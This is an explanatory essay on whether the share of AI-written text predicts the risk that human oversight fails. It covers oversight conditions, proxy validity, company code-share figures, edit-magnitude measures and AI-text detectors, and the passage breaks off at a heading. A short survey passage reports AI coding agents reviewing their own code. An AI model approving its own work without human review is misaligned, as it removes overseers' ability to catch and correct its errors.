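# Is the share of machine-written text a meaningful proxy for oversight risk?

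## The share of AI text, oversight risk, and what a proxy must do

The machine-written share is the fraction of a text, or of a collection of texts, that someone attributes to an AI system. Companies report it for their code, researchers estimate it for the web, and some universities cap it in student theses. Many people take a high share as a sign that humans have lost control of the content. They are treating the share, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for something hard to measure, the risk that human oversight of the text fails.

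In one hypothetical case, an AI system drafts 90% of the manual for an office label printer, and a technician then tries every instruction on the machine, corrects the errors and signs the manual off. In another, a nurse writes a patient leaflet for a new medicine but takes the daily dose from a chatbot, and nobody checks it against the prescribing information. The chatbot supplies less than 1% of the leaflet's words, but the leaflet is the more dangerous document because a wrong dose could put a patient in hospital.

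The leaflet clearly needs more oversight now than the manual does. The manual needed a good deal of oversight before the technician went through it, and its 90% share of machine-written text may have been a fair reason to send it to her. But her work removed most of the risk and hardly changed the percentage.

### What a language model does to a text

A large language model produces text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, as *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers first train the model on a vast body of writing. They then refine it with worked examples and rewards for desirable output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*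 (2026).

Drafting, completing and editing are all this same operation with different starting material. For a draft, the model starts from a request. For a completion, it starts from the writer's unfinished sentence and suggests a continuation, which the writer accepts or ignores. For an edit, it starts from a passage and an instruction, and it usually regenerates the whole passage, including the words it doesn't change. Newer systems may also write out intermediate reasoning or search the web before they answer. The chatbot's dose could therefore have come from a web page or from patterns in its training data, and the leaflet would look the same either way.

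Doses are a weak spot for this method. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts spelling, which follows patterns a model can learn, with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which don't. The paper shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first round of training should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training is supposed to reduce such errors, but most tests of models give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score. The researchers asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The dose of a rarely discussed medicine is probably more like a birthday than a spelling rule, and a wrong dose will still appear in a well-formed sentence.

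### Oversight and the ways it fails

Oversight here means people examining AI output with the ability and authority to correct or reject it, which is close to the definition in the research literature. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes it as supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence what the system does or what follows from it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight is deliberate, so somebody must have the job, and that it is effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a person who only scrolls through a page provides little oversight.

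Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions (including the ability to keep paying attention), and the intention to reduce the risk. The technician met all four. The nurse could have deleted the dose and would have wanted to, but she did not know it was doubtful. The amount of AI text is not one of the conditions, so it can matter only by affecting them, for instance if long machine drafts wear out a reviewer's attention. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. An editor who must approve forty drafts in a morning is in roughly that position.

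Oversight risk is the risk that oversight fails, and it has three parts. They often occur together, but each can occur alone.

An *undetected error* is a fault that passes every check before the text is used. Suppose a storekeeper compiles a parts list and asks a model only to put it into columns. The model swaps two digits in a part number, and the storekeeper and a colleague both read the list through and miss it. The list is wrong, even though the storekeeper's views haven't changed and both readers can answer for it.

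*Influence* is a change that AI assistance makes to what a writer says or believes. Suppose a columnist drafts a piece on rent control with a tool that keeps suggesting phrases that favour it, and she ends up arguing for the policy more warmly than she would have alone. All her facts are right, and she has weighed every line and will defend it in public.

An *accountability gap* exists when no person has understood and checked a text and can answer for it. For example, a program generates a council's holiday opening hours and posts them on its website by itself. The hours happen to be correct, and there was no writer for the program to sway, but nobody can tell a resident why the library closes early on the Friday.

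A large share of AI text does not by itself open such a gap. In the essay *Who wrote this?*, a writer who tracked public comments on a US securities proposal reports that the AI model Claude typed most of the words of an article, while the writer did the critical thinking and kept 26 versions and a log of every handoff. This is the writer's own account, but the records make it checkable. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI-text detection with the same title as the essay, similarly states that people and tools both contributed to it and that one human author accepts full responsibility for the result.

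The share could turn out to predict one of these failures and be useless for the others, so each needs its own test.

### What a useful proxy must do

The body-mass index (BMI) is probably the most familiar proxy in medicine. It is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, and doctors use it as a stand-in for harmful body fat.

At a minimum, a proxy should rise and fall with the risk. BMI does this over much of its range. *Unpacking adiposity* (Mancini, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) reviews a pooled analysis of 189 studies of people who had never smoked and had no chronic disease at the start. Death rates were lowest at a BMI of 20 to 25. They were 45% higher in the mildest class of obesity, 94% higher in the next and 176% higher in the most severe. But below 20, death rates rose as BMI fell. The leaflet suggests that oversight risk may also rise when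 the share of AI text is low, since few people would look for a single AI-supplied number on a page that a nurse wrote.

A proxy should also rank cases correctly, and this is harder. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Clinical Obesity in US Adults*, compared BMI with a newer definition that looks for excess fat together with damaged organs or limited movement. In a sample of 4,990 adults the two gave almost the same prevalence, 43.8% and 44.7%. But only 25.8% of adults met both definitions. Another 18.0% were obese by BMI alone and 18.9% by the clinical definition alone. The total came out nearly right while a large number of individuals landed in the wrong group. (Some of the mismatch may lie with the newer definition, which has critics of its own.)

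Ranking by a proxy tends to be least reliable at the top of the scale, which is where people act on it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of basketball, where height correlates with skill, but among the tallest people, the best few players are unlikely to be the very tallest. Similarly, an auditor who reads only the documents with the highest machine-written share could miss the riskiest ones.

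A proxy's relation to what it stands for should hold across settings, or the user should at least know how it shifts. The original BMI cut-offs came from studies of white populations. A large study in England, which Mancini and colleagues cite, found raised diabetes risk at much lower BMIs among people of Black, Chinese, Arab and South Asian ancestry. Similarly, a 50% share of AI text would have to indicate about the same oversight risk in a legal brief as in a product description, or each would need its own scale.

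A proxy must also add to what its user already knows. INTERHEART, a study of heart attacks with more than 27,000 participants in 52 countries, found a modest link between BMI and heart attack. The link lost statistical significance once the researchers accounted for eight other risk factors, including high blood pressure and diabetes, while waist-to-hip ratio remained informative. An overseer usually knows what kind of document is under review, and often who has checked it, so the share of AI text is worth collecting only if it improves the prediction beyond what those facts provide.

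The last requirement is that a proxy still track the outcome once it becomes a target. Drug trials illustrate this better than BMI does. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) describes one proxy that worked and one that failed. Lowering high blood pressure reduces heart attacks and strokes, so makers of a new blood-pressure drug only need to show that it lowers blood pressure. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are also associated with poorer survival, and some drugs suppress them well. But when researchers ran a randomised trial of those drugs, more of the treated patients died.

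For this reason *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical researchers, calls for evidence that the marker correlates with the outcome in individual patients and that a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the outcome. The second kind of evidence matters a great deal for AI text. Even if someone proved that documents with a higher share of AI text contain more errors, it would not follow that an organisation could reduce its errors by reducing that share.

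People can also change a measure without changing what it is meant to track. Manheim quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Universities’ AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives*, report that many Chinese universities set warning lines for undergraduate theses at between 20% and 40%, as scored by an AI detector, which estimates from the finished text alone whether AI wrote it. Some students removed technical terms and rearranged paragraphs to get under the line, which made their theses harder to read. One student told China Daily that she had lowered her score from 24% to 3.8% by methods such as changing the length of sentences and avoiding formal conjunctions. A law graduate told Hu and Zhang that supervisors rarely suggest substantive revisions to a final draft,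 because even a small change could push the thesis over the limit. If the graduate is right, the cap on AI text has reduced the amount of human review, but these are students' accounts and don't show how common the practice is.

### Why people use the share anyway

Software can produce a percentage for the share of AI text in seconds, whereas finding out whether a reviewer understood a document takes an interview or a second review. Manheim notes that counting a programmer's lines of code is easier than judging how well the code performs, and that managers who rely on such counts can come to mistake them for the goal. People who measure the share of AI text face the same temptation to treat it as the goal.

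The meaning of a percentage also depends largely on what went into it, even though the number looks objective. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026), a paper on scores of human contribution, recommends that each score name what it measures: how predictable the words were, who supplied the meaning, or what process actually produced the text. One document can score differently on each. Johnson, a technical writer, reaches a related conclusion from practice in *The difficulty of tracking and interpreting AI usage labels* (2025). He sees a benefit in marking AI use, because the mark prompts reviewers to be suspicious of confident statements. That is probably the best reason to record AI involvement at all. But he finds false precision in a label such as "human to AI, 80/20". A counterargument from an AI system may reshape an entire article, while a proofread may change only its commas, and the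 ratio does not distinguish between them.

The share can also be tracked over time, which makes it attractive for watching trends, but what a trend means depends on the scale. The user of a single document wants to know whether it needs more checking, while an organisation has more of a staffing question about how much review its output needs and where to put the reviewers. An average is a poor guide to staffing, since a share of 50% could mean that AI wrote half of the firm's documents outright or half of each one.

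An organisation's share of machine-written text also doesn't show who reviews that text. A firm where engineers read every change could report the same share as one where agents approve their own work. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, paid for by a company that sells AI code review and so has an interest in such findings. Of the respondents, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 14% said that they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

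The web as a whole has no overseer, since nobody has the authority to correct or reject it. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) reports signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages, a figure that describes what a reader is likely to come across. Pew acknowledges that its detector sometimes misjudges individual documents, though patterns still emerge across very large collections. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) takes a long plateau near 50% in a marketing agency's count of online articles as a sign that a feared takeover has not happened. That may be right about volume, but the same plateau could hold whether publishers dismissed all their fact-checkers or hired twice as many.

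## What counts as machine-written

Pew's 10% is a share of web pages, and the marketing agency's 50% is a share of articles. Software companies usually count characters or lines of code, and researchers who study editing count changed words. People also use the share more loosely, to mean how many of the ideas or decisions in a text came from AI. The same document can score close to zero on one of these measures and close to 100% on another.

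### Accepted characters

The most exact definitions come from programming, because the software that programmers write in can log every keystroke. Many of them use code completion, and accept a model's suggestion for the rest of a line or block with a single key. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, give a formula for the share of code that this kind of tool supplies:

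share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters)

In June 2024 the share was 50%, so Google's engineers were accepting about as many characters as they typed. Much of the accepted text was probably code the engineer had already decided to write, since the end of a line is often predictable from its beginning.

The formula leaves pasted text out of the denominator. If a programmer pastes in 300 lines from an older project, types 40 characters and accepts 60, the share is 60%, although almost all of the new code came from the older project. As worded, the formula also counts accepted text that the programmer later deletes, so an 80-character suggestion still adds 80 characters to the numerator if she deletes half of it a minute later. Chandra and Tabachnyk present the percentage as a rough measure of the tool's impact, which seems fair.

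Codeium, which later became Windsurf, defined its "percentage code written" differently. *The Golden Metrics*, a post by Nick on the company's blog, attributes each character of new code that reaches a codebase either to an accepted AI suggestion or to something else. By this measure, Codeium wrote 44.6% of its users' new code.

The same post shows why a company cannot calculate this figure just from how much its tool suggests. Codeium also measured how many characters its tool contributed, on average, each time a programmer did something in the editor, such as typing or deleting a character, and got 1.27. If every action were typing one character, the AI share would be 56% (1.27 AI characters for every typed one). The measured share was 11 points lower. Nick points out that people edit and delete the suggestions they accept, and that they also get blocks of code from older, non-AI tools.

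Both definitions date from a time when completion was the main way to write code with AI, and they work poorly for AI code produced in other ways. Google's formula leaves out pasted text, including code that a programmer copies from a chatbot. Read literally, Codeium's definition would count that code as "something else", along with human-written code.

The definitions can give very different figures for the same piece of ordinary prose, each correct for its own definition. Suppose a housing officer writes a notice to tenants about a new boiler, with 2,400 characters in 24 sentences. She pastes ten of the sentences (1,100 characters) from last year's notice, which a colleague wrote without AI. For the other 14, she types 850 characters and accepts 450 from short AI suggestions that finish each sentence. Google's formula gives 450 out of 1,300, or 35%. Codeium's gives 450 out of 2,400, or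 19%. Counting sentences that contain any AI text gives 14 out of 24, or 58%. If the housing association only counts documents in which staff used AI, this notice counts the same as one written entirely by a chatbot.

### What the companies counted

In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all put the AI share of their code at three-quarters or more. They did not all count the same thing, and it is hard to tell what two of them counted.

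Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in April that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). That wording doesn't specify whether the unit is characters, lines or whole changes to the codebase, or how to count a line that AI wrote and an engineer then rewrote. "Approved" is just as vague, since an engineer can approve a change after reading it for an hour or without reading it at all.

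Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the earlier figures as 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025. The 2024 figure is half the 50% that Chandra and Tabachnyk report for June 2024. The two can both be right, because the completion formula leaves out pasted text and perhaps much else that counts as new code. But a reader who combined the published figures without checking the units could conclude that Google's share fell after June 2024 and didn't return to 50% until the autumn of 2025.

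Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. According to a footnote, this figure counts lines merged to production, while the company's leaders put the share at 90% or more because they also count scripts and experimental code. The lines not credited to Claude include human work, but also some code by Claude that the attribution system missed and some that conventional programs generated automatically.

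The amount of code has grown as well. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when Claude's share was still tiny. If Claude wrote 80% of the new total, the remaining fifth would be 1.6 times everything the engineer used to merge. The AI share can therefore climb from almost nothing to 80% without a fall in the amount of code from other sources. This doesn't mean that engineers type more than before (one employee had written no code for about five months), because a fifth is the upper limit and includes automatically generated lines.

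An essay from late 2025, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, shows how much the share can depend on which code is counted, even within one company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI was writing 90% of the code there, then added that this was true on many teams but not uniformly. Drawing partly on private conversations with employees, the essay estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines, but probably closer to 90% of all useful code, including scripts that were run once and thrown away. These are one outsider's estimates, but the gap is plausible. As a commenter on the essay noted, AI makes small scripts and automated tests so easy to write that people produce far more of them, so a tool could write 90% of a company's new code while replacing only a little human coding.

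Another commenter imagined a company with nine simple web applications, all written by AI, and one set of core algorithms, written mostly by hand. The average AI-written share across the company could be 90% while people still wrote most of its most valuable code.

OpenAI's figure is the least precise of the three. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) gives two readings of a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. AI may write 80% of the lines that go into the company's codebase, or it may be involved in some way in 80% of the coding work, including work that people then revise. Brockman also said it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing, which fits the second reading better. He may not have been describing a measurement at all. JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* quotes him as saying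 that coding tools went from writing 20% of "your code" to writing 80% of it, which sounds more like a remark about programmers in general.

The definitions can change further when other people repeat the numbers. The newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* describes both Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures as the share of code that AI authored or co-authored, which is a much wider category than Anthropic's. If AI writes ten lines of a 500-line change, the whole change is arguably co-authored, but it adds only ten lines to Anthropic's count.

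Brockman also said at the same event that OpenAI still makes sure a human is responsible for all the code it merges, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026). This statement bears more directly on oversight than his first.

Individual engineers report even higher shares. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying he shipped 22 changes in one day and 27 the day before, each written entirely by Claude. In an eight-hour day, he could have spent about 22 minutes on each of the 22 changes if he did nothing else, though colleagues or an automated reviewer may also have read them.

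Surveys use still other definitions. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's figure alongside two of them. In one, by the software company Sonar, 979 people estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they themselves contributed in 2025. In the other, for the software company New Relic, two-thirds of 200 managers put the AI share of their organisations' weekly output between 51% and 75%, counting code that AI had generated or significantly reworked. The managers were estimating other people's work. Both surveys recruited people or companies that already used AI. EconoTimes notes that averaging these figures with Google's would not produce a share for the industry.

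Fraga (2026) reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* that by October 2026 Pichai himself was saying the percentage of AI-written code had lost its relevance at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead.

### How much an edit changes

Counts of lines and characters work best when AI writes something new. When AI edits a text that a person has already written, it matters how many words the edit touched and also how far it changed them. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, measure the two separately. They call the proportion of words that AI editing affected the scope, Q. The intensity, M, is how much those words changed on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall magnitude of the editing is the product of the two:

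S = Q × M

To train their system, the researchers align each original text with its edited version, first by matching identical stretches and then by pairing the words in between according to their meaning in context. A word kept from the original counts as unedited. A word that replaces another gets an intensity of 1 minus the similarity between the two, so a near-synonym scores low. A word with no counterpart in the original gets an intensity of 1. After training, the system estimates which words were edited, and how heavily, from the finished text alone. This makes it a kind of AI detector, with a similar margin of error.

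Very different edits can have the same S. For example, AI might edit two letters from a school to parents about a trip, each 200 words long after editing. In the first, it replaces 100 words with close synonyms. The scope is 0.5 and the intensity of each change is 0.2, so S is 0.1. In the second, it leaves 180 words alone and adds a 20-word sentence promising a full refund to any family that cancels. The scope is 0.1 and the intensity is 1, so S is again 0.1. The head teacher could sign the first letter after a quick look, but the second commits the school to refunds that perhaps nobody there has agreed to.

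Scope and intensity reflect different kinds of editing. When Bao and colleagues tested texts that a model had polished more and more heavily on request, scope rose steadily while intensity stayed fairly stable, so heavier requests mostly led the model to edit more words. They also compared nine editing commands from the writing tool Grammarly. Fixing mistakes barely changed either measure. Asking for more detail had the largest effect on scope, and paraphrasing had a relatively large effect on intensity.

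But neither number measures how important an edit is. In the first letter, changing "Thursday" to "Tuesday" would probably count as a mild edit, because the two words are close in meaning. Deletions are a bigger problem, because a word that AI has removed isn't in the finished text and so gets no label. If AI cut the line that tells parents to pack their child's inhaler and changed nothing else, every remaining word would match the original and the letter's true S would be zero.

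Human revision of AI text usually lowers its score, S. S fell in 96.8% of cases in a collection of AI-written texts that professional writers had edited, and in 66.5% of cases in a collection of AI answers that experts had edited. Both figures are for the version of the system trained without fully AI-written text. New human wording is what lowers the score, so a careful review that changes nothing leaves S the same.

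### Hard cases

An office worker asks a chatbot for a letter and then retypes it word for word. Because she typed every character, Google's and Codeium's formulas would both put the AI share at 0%. A detector analyzes only the finished text, so it would give the letter the same score whether she had retyped it or pasted it. The detector's result seems closer to what most people mean by "machine-written", since the wording is the chatbot's. Retyping does make her look at every word, but a fast typist can still copy a wrong date without noticing.

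Text that a person writes from an AI outline is harder to classify. Suppose a charity's policy officer asks a chatbot to plan a paper on school meals, gets five headings with a line of argument under each, and writes all 3,000 words herself. By word count, the paper is entirely hers. But the chatbot chose the five arguments, and if it left out the strongest objection, writing them up carefully won't restore it. Counting ideas instead of words would include the chatbot's contribution, but people would have to agree on what counts as one idea, since the same outline might contain five or twenty-five.

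For grammar correction, a log of who produced the final text can overstate AI's share. Suppose someone pastes in a 300-word draft and the model corrects six words. If the model regenerated the whole draft to do so, the log would attribute all 300 words to AI, while a comparison with the original would attribute six, or 2%. The comparison is clearly the better guide here, provided someone has kept the original. An overseer might still want to see the six words, since changing "may" to "must" can change what a contract requires.

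Almost every idea in a machine translation is the author's, so it would be odd to call the argument machine-written even though the machine produced all the wording. The translation can still introduce errors. The German word *Billion* means a million million, which in English is a trillion, so a system that carries it over unchanged makes a budget a thousand times too small. The author may understand the budget best and still be unable to check the English. For that kind of risk, it's probably more useful to know that a machine translated the document, and whether anyone who reads both languages has compared the versions, than to decide what share of it counts as machine-written.

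The share of machine-written text also leaves out the work of reading and rejecting suggestions, except indirectly when the writer types something else instead. Google's engineers accepted 37% of the suggestions that stayed on the screen for more than three-quarters of a second and passed over the rest. Chandra and Tabachnyk observe that people who write code increasingly become reviewers, and many of those rejections must have involved reading and judgement. The share also excludes any effect that a rejected suggestion may have had on the writer's thinking, which co-writing experiments have tried to measure.

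Detailed specification is perhaps the strongest counterexample to treating a high share of machine-written text as a loss of control. A programmer could have produced 100% AI-written code with a model from three years ago by specifying every line so precisely that he was practically typing it himself. One commenter on *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* describes a milder version. Claude writes more than 90% of his lines, but mostly as "a more heavily automated keyboard" under fairly close supervision, and he guesses that it does something interesting on its own perhaps 10% of the time.

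By contrast, someone might type "make a booking page for the clinic" and publish whatever comes back. That code is also 100% AI-written, but the model decided how long to store patients' phone numbers and whether a cancelled appointment becomes free again, and that person may not know there was anything to decide. Counting decisions instead of lines would distinguish the two cases. The decisions would need to be weighted, though, because naming a variable is a decision too.

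## How the share is estimated and how far the estimates can be trusted

Google can count the AI-suggested characters its engineers accept because it runs the software they write in. A teacher who has only the finished essay must ask the student how much AI wrote or infer it from the wording. All the published estimates of the machine-written share of web text are inferred from wording, and their errors are sometimes as large as the estimates.

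### Logs, self-reports and watermarks

A process log records what happens in the editor while someone writes, including each keystroke, paste, and AI suggestion the writer accepts or rejects. To calculate the AI share from the log, software labels each character by origin as it enters the document, updates the labels as the writer deletes and moves text, and divides the number of AI characters that remain by the total number remaining.

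Records like these are the closest thing to a correct answer for testing other methods. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) introduced AITDNA, a dataset of texts that people wrote together with AI in a real-world setting. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare AI detectors. The dataset has 353 English essays and scientific texts, 258 of them co-written, and gives the share of each text's tokens that came from a model. The median share for the co-written texts is 77%.

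A log records only what happens in the software that keeps it, so chatbot text that someone retypes appears as the writer's own typing. But a log can show timing, which nobody can recover from the finished text. If someone accepts a 600-word passage and sends the report five seconds later, the log is good evidence that the sender didn't read the passage.

Self-reports can cover uses that leave no trace in the wording, such as having a chatbot outline a paper. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) disclose that they used AI assistants to help edit *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, their study of AI text in research papers. That tells readers the purpose, which a detector couldn't, but not the amount. People who do give an amount are usually guessing. A student whose university caps AI text might want to guess low, while a manager who has just paid for an AI tool might want to guess high.

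A watermark is a hidden statistical mark that a model's developer builds into its output. In one design, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each new word, and the model slightly favours green words. Anyone who has the rule can check whether a text contains more green words than chance would produce. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* that watermarking only works if the model's owner takes part. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, consider text watermarks easy to circumvent, and had none available for the web pages they studied.

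### Detectors for single texts

Some AI detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Models tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treat unusually predictable text as a sign of AI. Binoculars, one such detector, compares the text's predictability with a baseline calculated from a pair of models. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled human and AI texts to tell the two apart. The company Pangram sells one and has also released an open version.

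Either kind of detector produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate, which is the share of AI texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of human texts that it flags.

Both rates depend heavily on the texts. Visokay and colleagues set the open Pangram detector to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard English test collection. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text to find. It flagged 4.5% of pages that were only in English and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests page templates triggered the detector. To check that the old pages were written by humans, the researchers ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of them. It flagged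 two, neither among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged.

Detection rates vary at least as much. On AITDNA's 258 co-written texts, the open Pangram detector flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%, so treating the raw flag rate as the share of machine-written text would give very different estimates depending on the detector.

It isn't always clear what counts as a detector's mistake, either. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, took 400 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier and asked language models to polish 10% of each. The best commercial detector classed 92% of the originals as human, but only 12% after two of the models had polished them. The researchers count the other 88% as false accusations because people wrote the articles, but a publisher that bans all AI editing would count them as correct.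 *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* found that no detector was consistently best across datasets and definitions of AI text.

### EditLens and the traces of editing

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to replace the yes-or-no answer with a scale. The researchers, most of them from Pangram, took human texts from before the release of ChatGPT and had language models edit them under 303 different instructions, ranging from minor corrections to heavy rewriting. They converted each original and its edited version into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured the distance between the two. They then trained a model to predict that distance from the edited version alone. The model's score runs from 0 for human text to 1 for fully AI-generated text.

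To check the distance measure, three people who read a lot of AI text compared pairs of edited versions and chose the one with more AI editing. Their choices agreed moderately with the measure, at 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

With two thresholds, EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90% accuracy. It did best on generated text and worst on edited text. A single AI edit raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average but lowered the score of an already AI-generated text by 0.05, so the score responds to AI's involvement and not just to any change. Bao and colleagues' overall editing score, which combines scope and intensity, ranks texts in much the same order.

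An EditLens score of 0.4 does not mean that AI wrote 40% of the words. That share can be calculated when a person writes one paragraph and AI writes the next, because there is a boundary between their text. But when AI paraphrases a person's paragraph, both contribute to every sentence, and Thai and colleagues argue that dividing authorship word by word makes no sense. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) describes a detector that tries to distinguish the drafter from the editor anyway. It uses the way the argument fits together to identify the drafter, and the style of short units of text to identify the editor.

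AI editing also leaves different traces from AI generation. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared about 5,000 human texts, 40,000 AI-generated texts and 273,000 AI-edited texts on 14 measures of style. Generated text consistently had a more varied vocabulary and more even word use than human text. A simple classifier using only these measures could tell generated from human text 92% of the time.

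AI editing had no such consistent effect. It made vocabulary only slightly more varied, and it made the spread of words less even with two of the three editing models but more even with the third. The clearest effect was a lower proportion of content words, such as nouns and verbs, but this is not much help in recognising generated text.

Shan and colleagues then tested how well different tools could separate the groups. They measured AUC, the chance that a tool ranks a random pair of texts, one from each group, in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. In separating human from edited text, the style classifier scored 0.80 and the stronger version of EditLens scored 0.97. In separating edited from generated text, the style classifier scored 0.98 and EditLens scored 0.85. EditLens was therefore better at detecting AI's involvement but worse at identifying whether a person wrote the original,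 so an estimate of the share needs both tools.

### Estimating the share for a whole collection

Liang and colleagues estimated how much AI text there was in peer reviews, the reports that experts write on papers submitted to a conference. They worked from the frequency of words across the reviews and did not judge any single review. In reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, a sentence was about 35 times as likely to contain the word "meticulous" as in earlier reviews.

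The principle is easiest to see with one word. Suppose that a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences. If AI wrote a fraction α of the sentences in a collection, the word should appear in this share of them:

(1 − α) × 1% + α × 11%

If the word actually appears in 2% of the sentences, α must be 0.1, or 10%.

The full method does this with every adjective at once. For each sentence x, it calculates P(x), the probability that a human sentence would contain exactly those adjectives. To get P(x), it multiplies together the human frequency of each adjective in the sentence, and one minus the frequency of each adjective that is absent. Q(x) is the same calculation with AI frequencies. If the collection is a blend, the probability of sentence x is

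(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)

The probability of the whole collection is the product of these over all its sentences. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so the method adds up their logarithms instead:

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

The estimate is the value of α that maximizes L(α), meaning the blend that makes the observed sentences most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. For a single word, this method gives the same 10% as the simple equation.

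Liang and colleagues took the human frequencies from reviews that predate ChatGPT, and the AI frequencies from reviews they generated with a model. When they tested the method on mixtures with a known AI share, it was off by less than 2.4 percentage points. In real reviews, it estimated the AI share at 10.6% of sentences for ICLR 2024 and 16.9% for a 2023 conference on language processing. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant rise.

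In tests of the method, proofreading by ChatGPT barely raised the estimate, but when ChatGPT expanded a reviewer's outline into full prose, the method counted the result as AI text. A reviewer who read the paper closely and wrote every criticism in notes for ChatGPT to expand could therefore add as much to α as one who had ChatGPT write the whole review without reading the paper.

The method assumes that human writing has the same word frequencies in the collection as in the reference texts, and its estimates can be well off when this is not true. Elazar and Antoniak applied it to the titles and abstracts of papers in a large online archive. For computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, it estimated that 13.1% of review papers (which survey a field or take a position on it) and 1.9% of other papers were AI-generated. The true figures must have been close to zero, and Pangram's commercial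 detector flagged none of the papers.

After correcting for this false signal, Elazar and Antoniak estimated from word frequencies that AI generated 28.2% of computer science review papers in 2025. Pangram's figure was 43.3%. For 2023, the word-frequency estimate was higher, at 12.9% compared with Pangram's 7.4%. Both methods show that AI text is increasing and is more common in review papers, but they give different estimates of how much there is. An abstract is also a poor guide to the rest of the paper. Of 430 papers whose abstracts Pangram had flagged, it flagged the full text of only 58%.

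*AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to more than two million biomedical papers. The estimated share of AI sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% for non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% for English-speaking ones. The starting figures predate ChatGPT, and the gap between them probably reflects a difference in style rather than in AI use, so the increases are more informative than the levels.

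### Correcting for detector error

The correction that Elazar and Antoniak used comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. When a detector runs on a collection, the texts it flags are a mixture of AI texts that it caught and human texts that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

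true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

This is the same equation as for one word, with the detector's flag in place of the word. Suppose a detector with a false positive rate of 2% and a detection rate of 80% flags 3% of the articles in a newspaper's archive. The true share of machine-written articles is then (3 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or about 1.3%, less than half the flagged share.

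When the flagged share is this small, the estimate of the true share depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. If that rate were 1%, the true share would be 2.5%, and if it were 3%, there would be no sign of AI text. Missed texts matter more when the flagged share is larger. If the same detector flagged 40% of the articles, the true share would be about 49%. Elazar and Antoniak assumed that the word-frequency method missed nothing, so their corrected figures may be somewhat low.

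### From the collection to a single text

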